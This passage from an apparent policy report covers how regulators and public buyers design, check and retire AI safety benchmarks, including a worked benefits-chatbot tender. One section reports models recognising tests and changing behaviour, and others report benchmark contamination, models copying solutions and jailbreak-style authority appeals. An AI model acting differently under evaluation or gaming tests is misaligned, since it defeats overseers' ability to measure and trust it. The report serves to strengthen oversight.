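MLCommons tests through channels it has agreed with AI companies, because thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would set off their abuse detection. But such an agreement can let the company know which traffic is the test, whereas Volkswagen's software had to detect emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An authority that uses these channels should also send a small share of its prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the results.

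A clause setting out the main safeguards could read: "The authority shall test each model on at least 1,200 prompts that the provider has not seen. Each year, a body independent of the authority and of providers shall review the prompts, the scoring and the pass mark, and publish its findings. The authority shall publish a random tenth of retired prompts within six months, unless publication could help someone cause serious harm."

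### The dispute over classified testing

The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is the extreme case of a secret official test, and the government has a strong reason to keep it secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A leak could also do more damage than leaking a fraud prompt, which spoils one test question, because a cyber task could show an attacker where to strike.

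Hickok objects to how little oversight comes with it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks vehicle safety, it publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

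Protect Democracy sued over the matter on 1 September 2026. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Although the scheme is formally voluntary, the group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

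The government gave its reasons on 30 October, when it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework and 28 messages that identify trusted partners to AI companies. In its letter, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

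By then, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse. It was not asking for the test questions, so the need to hide cyber tasks doesn't by itself justify the refusal. The framework may contain sensitive details, but the government said it could not release even part of any record.

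In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check the test without publishing it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

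These assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. They would be appointed by the Department of Defense, which contains the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the scheme covers. An assessor that found the agency's test badly flawed would have to tell its sponsor. Congress could strengthen the arrangement by requiring the assessors to send Congress an unclassified summary with the number of models tested, the margin of error and any disagreement over a result.

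Retired items could help here too, but less than for a fraud test. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, a task based on that flaw is less useful to an attacker. It could still reveal what the government looks for, so the agency might show it only to cleared reviewers. Waiting wouldn't make DualChem items safe to publish, because no update can stop a dangerous chemical reaction from working.

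## Telling when a test has stopped working, and retiring it

Even a hidden, rotating test can stop working if model developers learn its style or fraudsters change their methods, and its builders may not notice. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks and found that they often had no idea whether anyone was using their work. "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used," one said. The field also has no settled rules for retiring a benchmark. A regulator that names a test therefore has to check for itself whether it still works.

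### Five checks and what they reveal

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores among the best models | Saturation | Whether the models are safe or only good at the test |
| Parallel test (a freshly written test of the same quality) | Gains that don't extend beyond the official prompts | Models that behave differently in anything that looks like a test |
| Reworded prompts | Models that have learned the official wording | Gains limited to the kinds of fraud in the test |
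| Audit of the answer key | Prompts that penalise good replies or reward bad ones | Gaming of prompts that are sound |
| Incident reports compared with scores | A gap between test results and real use | Harm that nobody reports |

The spread of scores is the cheapest check, since the authority already has the data. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned it into an index that runs from 0 to 1:

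R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e<sup>−R²</sup>

The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two scores. When the gap is relatively small, the index is close to 1 and the test no longer separates the models. Of 60 well-known language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

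A drafter who copies the 0.7 into a rule should also copy the settings used to calculate the index. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results. Suppose the best model scores 98 per cent on FraudPrompt-400 and the fifth-best scores 95. The index is 0.76 (high saturation) if the 400 prompts are treated as 20, but below 0.01 (very low) if all 400 are counted. When the researchers used the full number of questions in their own data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

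They also found no sign that hidden test sets saturate more slowly, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can be good news. If every chatbot really does refuse to help with fraud, they should all score near the maximum, and the test can still serve as a minimum standard. A high index value could mean this, or it could mean that models have been tuned to the test, so it is a reason to run the other checks.

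Rewording the official prompts shows whether a model has learned their exact phrasing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests in the original English and four other forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. The average rate of unsafe replies changed little. But of the requests a model had handled safely in the original wording, 5 to 13 per cent got an unsafe reply in at least one other form.

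Some of that could have been chance, since four more attempts give a model four more opportunities to fail. The researchers therefore repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, and no safe reply became unsafe. They also checked that the new versions still asked for the same thing. A regulator needs both controls. It should also reword harmless requests, because the models began refusing 6 to 18 per cent of those in at least one new form.

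Errors in a test's answer key can survive careful review. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 programming tasks, three engineers to each task, and kept 500 for a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a later audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, most often automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model without inside knowledge of the tasks would therefore have struggled to score much above 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

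The flawed tasks also helped expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it had information about the later change to the software. A regulator can use errors in a test's answer key in the same way. If the key wrongly marks a harmless request as one to refuse, and a chatbot refuses that request but answers similar ones, it may have learned the key.

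Comparing scores with incidents is the only one of the five checks that uses evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues point out that safety benchmark developers often assume a link between their tasks and real-world harm without justifying it. If a chatbot's failure rate falls from 8 to 2 per cent, the number of frauds it assists should fall by three-quarters, or by half if fraudsters make twice as many requests. If banks still trace as many frauds to it as before, the test may not be tracking real-world harm.

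However, incident counts also change when banks improve their reporting or when fraudsters move to another product. The data are often poor as well. Gasser and colleagues, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. Incidents can give a regulator reason to investigate a test, but they will rarely be enough to justify retiring it.

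### A parallel test that disagrees with the official one

Suppose an authority tests successive versions of one company's chatbot. The official test and the parallel test have 1,000 prompts each, and the authority writes new parallel prompts for each version so that the company can't learn them.

| | Official test | Parallel test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 92% | 91% | 1 point |
| Two years later | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

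The official results suggest that the chatbot now fails a quarter as often as it did, but the parallel results suggest no improvement.

The standard error of the later gap is √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.05 percentage points. The 8-point gap is more than seven times that size, so chance does not explain it. The 1-point gap in the first year and the 1-point fall on the parallel test are smaller than one standard error and could easily be chance.

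The company may have tuned its chatbot to the official prompts, but the new parallel test may also be harder than the official one. To check, the authority can run both tests on a stored reference model of the kind used for equating, which nobody has tuned to either set of prompts. If the reference model scores 85 per cent on the official test and 77 on the parallel one, difficulty could account for the whole gap. If it scores 85 and 84, difficulty explains about one point, and the remaining seven points are still more than three standard errors, even after allowing for chance in the reference model's scores.

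A new test can easily differ from the old one in more than its questions, as *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) shows. It rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and gave both versions to 14 models, with the same AI judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.90 to 0.91. Half of the new prompts opened with an appeal to authority designed to get around a model's safeguards, so the models that fell furthest may just be more vulnerable to that trick, and the drops alone don't show that developers had tuned them to the old prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions, but at least on the new prompts, their providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model, so those scores don't measure the models themselves.

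A change in scoring could also create the gap. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions given to an AI judge, and the share of one model's replies rated harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. The authority should therefore score both sets of replies with the same judge and the same instructions. Where a score decides compliance, Caban (2026) proposes in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement between judges should be at least 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many published evaluations report no such statistic.

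If difficulty and scoring don't explain the gap, the reworded prompts can narrow down the cause. If the chatbot scores 97 per cent on reworded versions of the official prompts, it has learned to refuse the kinds of fraud in the official test. This is a real but limited improvement, and the authority can broaden the test. If it scores 91 per cent, it has mostly learned the wording, and the authority needs to replace the official prompts.

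### When a model recognises the test

A parallel test can agree perfectly with the official one and still be wrong if the model recognises both as tests. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Volkswagen's software did the same in emissions tests.

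*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, a model that guessed would pick out the test half the time. The 12 models' results correspond to picking it out between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Research from 2025 had already found that leading models could do this better than chance.

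Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked afterwards, the older version identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and the newer one 45.5 per cent. But the share of tests in which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A regulator that counted only these unprompted remarks would have thought models were recognising tests less often.

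A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Other researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test and found that the model's safety behaviour changed, so recognition does affect behaviour in at least some models.

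Suppose a chatbot refuses 98 per cent of fraud requests when they are short, tidy prompts, but only 90 per cent when they come up in the middle of an ordinary conversation. If the official test uses short, tidy prompts, it and a parallel test in the same style would both give 98 per cent. The authority would take the agreement as proof that the official test still worked, even though both tests missed the lower refusal rate in conversation.

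To catch this, some of the parallel prompts have to look like real use. The authority could place fraud requests inside conversations modelled on ones that users have agreed to share, including their typing errors and changes of subject. It could then mix these with genuine conversations and ask a leading model to pick out the tests. If the model does so easily, the prompts are not realistic enough.

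Some tests will always look like tests, because nobody yet uses AI for the dangerous task they involve. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that this is less of a problem when the task makes the model suspicious, since the same task would also do so in real use. It is more serious when the clue is in the test environment, such as a fake company with only three files on its server.

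A regulator can also ask for the developer's own data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer counts how often the model says it is being tested, both in safety tests and in real traffic. A much higher rate in the tests suggests they are unrealistic. But the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without saying so, so a low rate is only weak evidence that the tests are realistic.

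### A framework for retiring a test

Once the checks have found a fault, someone has to decide whether it is serious enough to retire the test. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, offer a framework for this decision. They list seven grounds for retirement, illustrated here mostly with a fraud test:

- Saturation: every leading chatbot scores 98 or 99 per cent.
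- Contamination: the prompts have entered the models' training data.
- Statistical bias: an unbalanced mix of items lets a crude strategy score well. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records as safe or unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of 21 real models on the main measure, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found.
- A high rate of annotation errors: the answer key is often wrong. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review that found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it analysed in MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.
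- Task obsolescence: the prompts concern cheque fraud, but banks no longer accept cheques.
- Invalidated assumptions: the test assumes that a chatbot can only write a phishing email, but chatbots can now send one.
- Semantic drift: a harmless slang term has come to mean stolen card details, so the key marks the wrong reply as safe.

They set no thresholds and expect the grounds to develop through precedent, like case law. This suits researchers, but a company needs to know when the test it has prepared for might be retired. A rule can provide some certainty by setting a numerical trigger for review and leaving the decision to judgement. For example, it could read, "The authority shall review the test if a model's score exceeds its score on a parallel test by at least three percentage points and by more than two standard errors."

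A test can be retired in part or in full. Removing leaked prompts can often fix contamination, and rebalancing the mix of prompts can often fix statistical bias. An obsolete task or a false assumption usually means retiring the whole test. Annotation errors can justify partial or full retirement, depending on how many there are. A partly retired test needs a new version number so that nobody compares scores from before and after the repair.

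The authority first assesses the test by examining the evidence and consulting the test's developers and users. It then publishes a report that gives its reasons, a timetable, any alternative test and advice on how to interpret past results. Finally, it notifies users through the channels where the test first appeared, and contacts them directly where a decision depends on the scores.

Anyone affected by a retirement can appeal. The authority must name a contact, set a deadline for its answer and consider partial retirement as an alternative. A board of independent experts adds a check on the authority. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety institute urgently retires a chemistry test before telling the university group that wrote it. The group appeals and makes the corrections the institute asks for, and the institute then directs users to the new version. A drafter should add that an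 appeal doesn't suspend a retirement when delay could cause serious harm. Otherwise, a company that depends on the old test could appeal just to gain time.

San Joaquin and colleagues also describe how the EU AI Office could use the framework. The office would regularly review benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and publish a list of those it had fully or partly retired. It would also inform national authorities. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their published test results by a deadline. The office could accredit other bodies to cover less urgent risks.

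The legal basis for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper relies on Articles 15 and 51 of the AI Act, but neither expressly lets the AI Office ban a test. A non-binding list could still have some effect, because the EU's code of practice requires state-of-the-art evaluations and a company would struggle to call a retired test state of the art.

### Obstacles to retirement

No regulator appears to have formally retired an AI test. China came closest in 2025, when it replaced its testing document but kept the sample sizes and pass marks. The best recent examples of retiring a test come from developers, and they show how hard it is to choose a replacement.

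San Joaquin and colleagues include a partly fictional retirement report for the original SWE-bench, dated May 2025, which recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. Nine months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. These tests measure programming, not safety, but a law that had followed each recommendation would have adopted two flawed tests in just over a year. An authority should therefore audit a replacement as thoroughly as the test it is retiring.

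Companies have an interest in whether a test is retired. Those that score best on an old test will want to keep it. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading developers no longer report scores on two saturated benchmarks, the ones on which Indian models do best. Leading developers, meanwhile, can gain from retiring a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. OpenAI's audit may still be right, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after catching models copying solutions. But a regulator should rely on its own checks, or on several sources with different interests.

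Someone also has to pay for the checks and the replacement. A benchmark's developers may have run out of money, as in another scenario in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, where nobody is left to answer the institute's letters. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the cost of a useful new question rises faster and faster as AI improves, because fewer people can write one that still challenges the best AI systems. This will matter a great deal for tests of advanced chemistry but less for fraud prompts, whose writers need to know the latest scams but don't have to write questions that are hard for the AI to answer.

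A fee on tested companies could cover the cost of a new parallel test. If a fraud prompt costs €50 to write and check, a test of 1,000 prompts costs €50,000, or about €830 for each of 60 approved chatbots. The fee should go to the authority, so that the test's owner doesn't lose income by admitting the test has failed.

### Moving to the new test

Suppose the authority has approved those 60 chatbots under the old test, and 12 of them would fail the new one. It has to decide how long the two tests should overlap and what to do about those 12.

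| Transition term | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Weak approvals stop at once | Companies close to a launch have to wait, and the authority sets the new pass mark with few results |
| Six months in which companies must pass the old test and report a score on the new one | The authority can set the new pass mark from real results | Companies pay for two tests, and the authority keeps approving products on a test it distrusts |
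| Six months in which a pass on either test is enough | Companies pay for only one test | Companies with weak models will choose the old test |
| Earlier passes stay valid indefinitely | No disruption | The 12 chatbots stay on sale, and old products face a lower standard than new ones |
| Earlier passes expire after 12 months | Companies have time to improve their models | Some of the 12 may stay on sale for a year, and the authority must retest five chatbots a month |
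| Immediate retest of every approved model | The authority finds the 12 quickly | It needs far more staff, and customers may suddenly lose a service |

For a moderate harm such as fraud, the authority can reasonably require both the old and new tests for six months and let earlier passes expire after 12 months. It can retest the most widely used chatbots first, which removes much of the risk early. If the harm could be severe, the authority should stop using the old test at once and retest every approved model.

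A long notice period also gives companies a reason to rush weak models through the old test before it ends. The authority can prevent this by making passes granted after the announcement expire sooner. If the old answer key penalised good replies, the authority should also rescore the models that failed, without the faulty prompts and at no charge, because some companies lost sales through its mistake.

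A retirement clause could read: "The authority shall announce the retirement of a test six months before it takes effect. During those six months, providers shall pass the old test and report their score on the new one. An approval based on the old test remains valid for 12 months after that test ends if it was granted before the announcement, and for three months if it was granted later. If continued use of the old test could lead to serious harm, the authority may end it immediately and order retests."

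## Writing an evaluation clause for a tender

A public buyer needs a chatbot for a particular job and can test the bidders' products on that job before paying, whereas a regulator has to write one rule for every chatbot on the market, whatever people use it for. The buyer can also replace a poor test in the next tender, and ending a contract is a much smaller step than taking a product off the market.

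The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires public buyers to treat bidders equally and to publish their award criteria, normally with the weight of each. They must also be able to verify what bidders tell them, so a buyer that gives points for a benchmark score needs some way to check it. The directive covers purchases of every kind and names no AI benchmark.

### What American buyers ask for

In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies what to require when they buy a language model. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements an executive order on truthfulness and political neutrality, so it is mostly about bias and accuracy. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a summary card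 for the model, system or data. The cards often include benchmark scores, but the developer decides which ones. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's bias test results and for benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.

The memorandum doesn't name a benchmark or set a score. It advises agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. An agency can also use the vendor's answers to compare bids, but only if the tender lists relevant evaluation factors. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise. Its main weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the vendor, which can report the tests its model does best on.

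The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, wants to run tests itself. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, let the government test the system, in the form government staff would use, at any time "using its own benchmarks". The contractor had to provide tools for running those tests automatically. The draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, so the government could keep them secret and the contractor could not train a model on them.

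GSA revised the clause after two rounds of public comment, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the contractor now has to make only "best efforts" to provide the testing tools. Neither account mentions a named benchmark or a pass mark.

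A secret test is easier to defend after the award than before it, because the agency is no longer comparing bidders and secrecy can't favour one over another. But the clause doesn't appear to require the government to explain why it suspended a product, so the contractor may never learn what went wrong. A buyer choosing between bidders should at least tell them what the test measures and what result they need.

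In October 2026, industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council, which writes the main federal purchasing rules, to set standards for AI. No federal rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). A rule on this would not tell an agency how to test a chatbot it wants to buy, but it could affect the test if the agency uses an AI model to score the bidders' answers.

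### How a copied score becomes a market rule

Few buyers write a contract from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate and only 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness and accountability. Some contracts ran for a decade or more. States also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without holding their own competition. This saves money, but it can tie many governments to the same terms.

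Federal terms spread in similar ways. In May, the US Department of Energy passed the budget office's principles on to its own purchasing staff (DOE 2026). GSA planned to add its new clause in November to the standing contracts many agencies use to buy commercial products, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). None of this evidence concerns benchmark scores, but a score could spread through the same channels.

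Suppose one city requires a score of 95 per cent on FraudPrompt-400. Training a chatbot to reach that score would cost a supplier €100,000, but the contract would bring in only €40,000 in profit, so the supplier doesn't do the training. Then 39 other cities copy the clause. If the supplier expects to win ten of the 40 contracts, those contracts would bring in €400,000, four times the cost of training. A supplier without the score can't win any of the 40, so the benchmark has become a condition of doing business in this market, although no legislature has discussed it.

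The first city can't undo this alone. If it drops the benchmark, 39 tenders will still require it and suppliers will keep training for it. Each city can change its own clause but has little reason to go first, since copying the usual wording takes little work and is easy to defend if something goes wrong.

Copying a clause is harmless if it describes a procedure, such as "test the chatbot on 1,000 of your own enquiries", because each buyer will use different questions. A buyer that cites a benchmark should state in the tender why it chose that one and how long it expects the choice to remain suitable, so that an official who copies the clause three years later can at least see that it is out of date.

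### A method from NIST

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), published as a draft in August 2026, helps a buyer design a test but doesn't provide a benchmark to cite. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework has four stages and produces an assessment suited to one organisation's aims. The organisation runs AI systems through "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

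For a buyer, the most useful part of NIST's method is the order of the steps. The organisation first states its objectives and only then decides what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean, as an article in Corporate Compliance Insights explains. A buyer who starts with a well-known benchmark does this backwards. The article also warns that organisations tend to turn an established framework into a set of checkboxes, until completing the process matters almost as much as finding the risk. That could happen to NIST's method too if buyers began to demand "a TEVV-Athlon" without asking about the results.

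NIST invited comments until 6 October, including from procurement specialists, and said it may publish the comments. Its earlier outline for an international testing standard was similarly flexible and did not prescribe methods, because they were changing so quickly.

### A tender for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits. Its offices receive 4,000 enquiries a month by phone and at the counter. A typical one is: "My partner moved out last month and my hours got cut, do I still get help with the rent?"

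The city asks its caseworkers what goes wrong when someone gets bad advice. If the chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify, they may never apply. If it wrongly tells them they do, they may have to repay money they have already spent. Someone about to be evicted needs a caseworker the same day, not a list of links. An abuser might also use the chatbot to find out about a former partner's claim. The city decides to test for each harm separately, because a good average score could hide a serious failure on one of them.

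The city publishes this table in the tender, along with the scoring rules and 20 sample enquiries with model answers. It never uses the samples for scoring.

| What the city tests | Hidden enquiries | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct advice on who can claim and how much | 1,000 | At least 964 correct |
| Sends people in urgent trouble to a caseworker | 500 | No more than one missed |
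| Protects other people's claims | 500 | No more than one failure |

A chatbot that sent everybody to a caseworker would never give wrong advice, so the scoring rules count a needless referral as an error.

To make the hidden enquiries, the city takes real ones from the past year and removes names and other identifying details, but keeps the spelling mistakes and the rambling. One caseworker writes the correct answer to each and another checks it. There won't be enough real examples of urgent trouble or attempts to pry into someone else's claim, so caseworkers write more, based on cases they remember.

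If the city already has a chatbot, its supplier has probably seen thousands of residents' questions. Drawing the test from the chatbot's logs would give that supplier an unfair advantage, so the city uses only phone and counter enquiries. All bidders answer the same questions in the same week. The bidders run the chatbots on their own servers and can keep the questions, so the city never reuses them.

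The city wants at least 95 per cent of the advice to be correct. With 1,000 enquiries, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the city sets the pass mark at 964 correct answers. A chatbot whose true accuracy is 95 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of passing.

This caution means a chatbot that is right 97 per cent of the time has about a one in nine chance of failing on the first 1,000 questions. Any bidder with between 950 and 963 correct answers therefore gets a second set of 1,000 and passes with a combined score of at least 1,920 out of 2,000. In the two smaller tests, the city can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent if the chatbot fails once in 500.

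Bidders whose chatbots pass then compete on price and ease of use, and a higher test score earns no extra points. A difference of ten correct answers between two bidders could be chance, and the city doesn't want to award a contract on that basis.

The supplier will probably change the underlying model several times during the contract. GSA's final clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The city copies the 30-day period but makes access a firm duty. Each new model must pass a test on a full set of fresh enquiries before it can replace the old one.

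Many suppliers, however, don't control the model they sell. Zava cites a Claude model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after giving developers 61 days' notice. A supplier that built on that model could not have kept it running, whatever its contract said. Under GSA's clause, a contractor in that position only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. If residents depend on the service, the city can't wait for its supplier's best efforts, so it requires the supplier to name a second model at the start and have it pass the same test. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, which is a good reason for the city to keep its questions and scoring outside any supplier's software.

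A chatbot can also change without a new model, for example if the supplier rewrites its instructions or adds a filter. GSA's clause requires notice within seven days after the contractor identifies a change that makes the system materially worse, but residents may already have received bad advice by then. The city therefore also sends the live chatbot 200 new enquiries each month without warning. This sample is large enough to detect a fall from 97 to 88 per cent, but not from 97 to 95.

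**The remedy.** A new model that fails the evaluation doesn't go live. If the chatbot already in use fails, the city can immediately switch off the affected topic and send those questions to caseworkers. It doesn't pay for that topic until the supplier has fixed the fault and the chatbot has passed a retest. The supplier must also hand over the records the city needs to find residents who received wrong advice, since ending the contract wouldn't help someone who missed a deadline because of that advice.

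American buyers have tried several versions of the final step. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After termination for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system at 25 per cent of the affected order. A cap makes it easier for smaller companies to bid, but the city should make sure it doesn't also apply to the cost of correcting residents' claims.

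The main clause could read:

"Before award and before any change of model, the supplier shall let the city test the chatbot, as residents will use it, on enquiries the supplier has not seen. The chatbot shall achieve the results in Annex A. The supplier shall give the city access to each new model at least 30 days before it is due to enter service, and shall not put it into service until it has passed the city's tests. The supplier shall not use test enquiries to train or adjust any model. If the chatbot fails a test while in service, the city may suspend all or part of it immediately, and the supplier shall correct the fault within 30 days. The city may end the contract if the chatbot then fails again."

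### The same tender with a public benchmark

The city could have written one sentence instead, requiring a score of at least 95 per cent on FraudPrompt-400. Bidders may already have their scores, and the city could check them in an afternoon. But the benchmark has no questions about rent support or evictions. It also tests the model alone, whereas residents will use a product that adds the city's documents, the supplier's instructions and several filters to the model.

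Suppose two companies bid:

| | FraudPrompt-400 | Advice on the city's hidden enquiries | Wrong answers per 4,000 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 97% | 91% | 360 |
| Chatbot B | 93% | 97% | 120 |

Under the one-sentence clause, the city would exclude Chatbot B and buy Chatbot A, and residents would get three times as much wrong advice. These figures are invented, and in another tender the two tests might give the same result. But the city couldn't know that without running its own test.

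The retest would also be weak, because the supplier could train each new model on the public questions first. An "or equivalent" clause would let Chatbot B's supplier offer a different fraud test, but the city would still learn nothing about the quality of the advice.

A public score can still be useful as background. The city could ask every bidder for its FraudPrompt-400 result without setting a pass mark, and question a company whose result was unusually low. It should tell bidders in the tender how it will use the score, so that no bidder loses points under a criterion it didn't know about.

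### What testing costs and how buyers can share it

Each hidden enquiry takes caseworkers about 15 minutes to prepare, which costs €10 at €40 an hour. A full round has 2,000 enquiries. If the city expects three new models in the first year, it needs four rounds plus the reserve of 1,000 for close results. That makes 9,000 enquiries, or €90,000 before scoring. A buyer might accept this cost on a contract of about $1 million, the median value the Federation of American Scientists gave for the state AI contracts in an older dataset. It is too much for a town that wants to spend €60,000 on a chatbot.

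A smaller test is cheaper but more likely to fail good bidders. With 300 enquiries, the margin of error grows to about 2.5 points, and the town would have to require 293 correct answers to be equally confident that the true rate was at least 95 per cent. A chatbot that is right 97 per cent of the time would fail about two times in three. The town could lower the mark, but then it would accept more weak products. Either way, it should publish its choice before the bids arrive.

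Evaluation also costs bidders money. PSC (2026), an association of American government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and lighten the compliance burden. Answering the questions costs a supplier very little, since the chatbot produces the answers. Connecting the chatbot to a different testing system for every buyer could cost far more, and the expense would be hardest on small suppliers. Buyers can reduce it by agreeing on one technical interface and one format for results. Sharing an interface doesn't give suppliers test material to train on, as sharing a set of questions would.

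Sharing the questions saves much more money. If 20 towns apply the same national benefit rules, each can write 450 enquiries for a shared pool of 9,000 and pay €4,500 instead of €90,000. Larger efforts may follow. Tech Jack Solutions reported in March 2026 that GSA and NIST had announced joint work on evaluating AI for federal purchases. Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend roughly $5.4 trillion a year on public purchasing, and the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026) describes plans for tools to help them buy better AI.

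A shared pool can become the common test the towns wanted to avoid. A supplier that learns its style and most common topics gains an advantage in 20 tenders at once, and one leak spoils the questions for everybody. The pool will also tend to leave out questions about local matters, such as a town's own hardship fund, because the other 19 towns can't use them.

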